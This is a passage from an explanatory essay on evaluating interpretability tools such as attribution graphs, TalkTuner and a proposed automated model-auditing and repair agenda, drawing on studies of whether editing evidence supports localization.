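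An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show which features led to a particular output and how they influenced one another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the method, which replaces parts of the model with an easier-to-interpret component trained to imitate them. The graph traces the steps of the computation in this replacement model.

Anthropic's open-source tools let people generate graphs for their own prompts on Neuronpedia, annotate them and share them. In a well-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The user follows the arrows from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, Austin. She groups features that seem to have the same meaning and names each group. She can then test her reading by turning down the Texas features and checking whether the model still answers Austin. If she shares the annotated graph,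 other people can repeat the test.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and the graph captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours each, 100,000 refusals would take one person about 150 working years, and a loan file is much longer than those prompts. Attribution graphs are therefore practical only for a few cases that the reviewer has already chosen by another method. She also has to repeat any important test on the original model, because the replacement model may behave differently.

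TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype, shows much less of a model's internals, but people can read it without training. It is a dashboard beside a chatbot that shows the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as estimated from the language model's internal activity. Users can change these values and see how the chatbot's answers change. If the lender's chatbot gave an applicant less helpful advice after inferring that she was poor, a reviewer could change that one value and ask the question again.

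In a user study, people appreciated seeing this information and felt more in control of the chatbot, and the dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour. These results mostly describe people's experience, so they don't show how many biased answers a reviewer would find with the dashboard compared with reading the conversations alone.

Researchers have run user studies of ExCritique, TalkTuner and the interactive reasoning formats, but only the study of the reasoning formats measured how well people found known errors. Anthropic used worked examples to present attribution graphs, and Transluce did the same for Docent. These examples show that the tools can lead to interesting findings, but not what share of faults an ordinary reviewer would find.

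### Judging an explanation by the repair it leads to

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a more demanding test for explanations. An explanation of a model's internals should let an expert find an error, and a software tool should then be able to correct the model. The proposal is a research agenda from Oxford and has no experimental results yet.

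In one of its examples, a family doctor asks a medical model why it made a recommendation about surgery. A second model, the "investigator", has been trained to answer questions about the medical model's internal activity, and its answer is that the patient's hair colour played a part. When the doctor objects, a software agent locates the parts of the medical model that seem responsible, compares several ways of editing them, and permanently applies the one that fixes the problem with the least damage. It then tests the edited model on new cases and checks whether it has started using a substitute for the removed information. For example, a model that can no longer use age might use date of birth instead.

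To evaluate such a system, Barez would plant faults in models, such as a bias against one group of patients. Researchers would measure how many of the faults experts found, how quickly they found them and how often they flagged correct outputs. They would compare these results with those of experts who had no explanation, or only a chain of thought. They would also measure whether the repair worked on new cases and whether it damaged the model's other abilities.

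The best argument for this approach is that it should expose explanations that are merely plausible. If an explanation attributes a mistake to hair colour when the real cause is age, the expert will ask for the wrong correction and the model will keep making the same mistake. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this. Planting faults would also let researchers determine whether the problems people flagged were real, which was not possible in the ExCritique study. Researchers could also count false alarms to tell whether an explanation helps experts find errors or just makes them suspicious of everything.

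However, one of the proposed checks is weaker than it looks. The agent can repair the medical model by adjusting it until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the recommendations. It then verifies the repair by asking the same investigator the same question. The adjustment may have changed only the activity that the investigator reads, while hair colour still affects the recommendations. Tests of the model's behaviour, which Barez also proposes, provide better evidence. For example, the lender could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

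The expert may also ask for a harmful correction. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and suggests steering the model towards it in similar cases. But jet lag doesn't make people short of breath, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. A tool could make this correction exactly as asked and leave the model more dangerous. Barez acknowledges that the system depends on the quality of its experts.

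A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation was true, because an edit can work even when the explanation points to the wrong part of the model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly. To find where the model stored each fact, they disrupted its processing of the subject (such as the Space Needle) so that it could no longer produce the answer (Seattle). They then restored the model's normal activity a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back.

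This method's results had almost no relation to how well edits worked, although editing the layers it identifies should be the best way to change a fact if the method finds where that fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the method's results raised this only to 94.8%.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a case where the evidence from editing was even more misleading. An earlier method had picked out 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as representing truthfulness. Simple edits to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the method had found the right heads.

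Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen 16, and about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective alone. An edit working at the chosen heads was therefore not evidence that truthfulness was located there.

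Barez's planned experiments could address part of this objection. They include a comparison with editing methods that don't use the system's explanations and, for planted faults, a check of whether the system found the parts of the model that were responsible. They don't include a comparison with equally well-optimised edits at random locations, which Wang and Veitch's results suggest is needed. If those edits fix the model just as well and do no more damage, the repair isn't evidence for the explanation.

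How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A developer who wants to stop the lender's model from using postcodes can accept a repair if the repaired model passes thorough behavioural tests, even if the explanation that prompted the repair was wrong. An auditor who has to certify that the explanation is true cannot rely on those tests alone, because the model could pass them even if the explanation were false.
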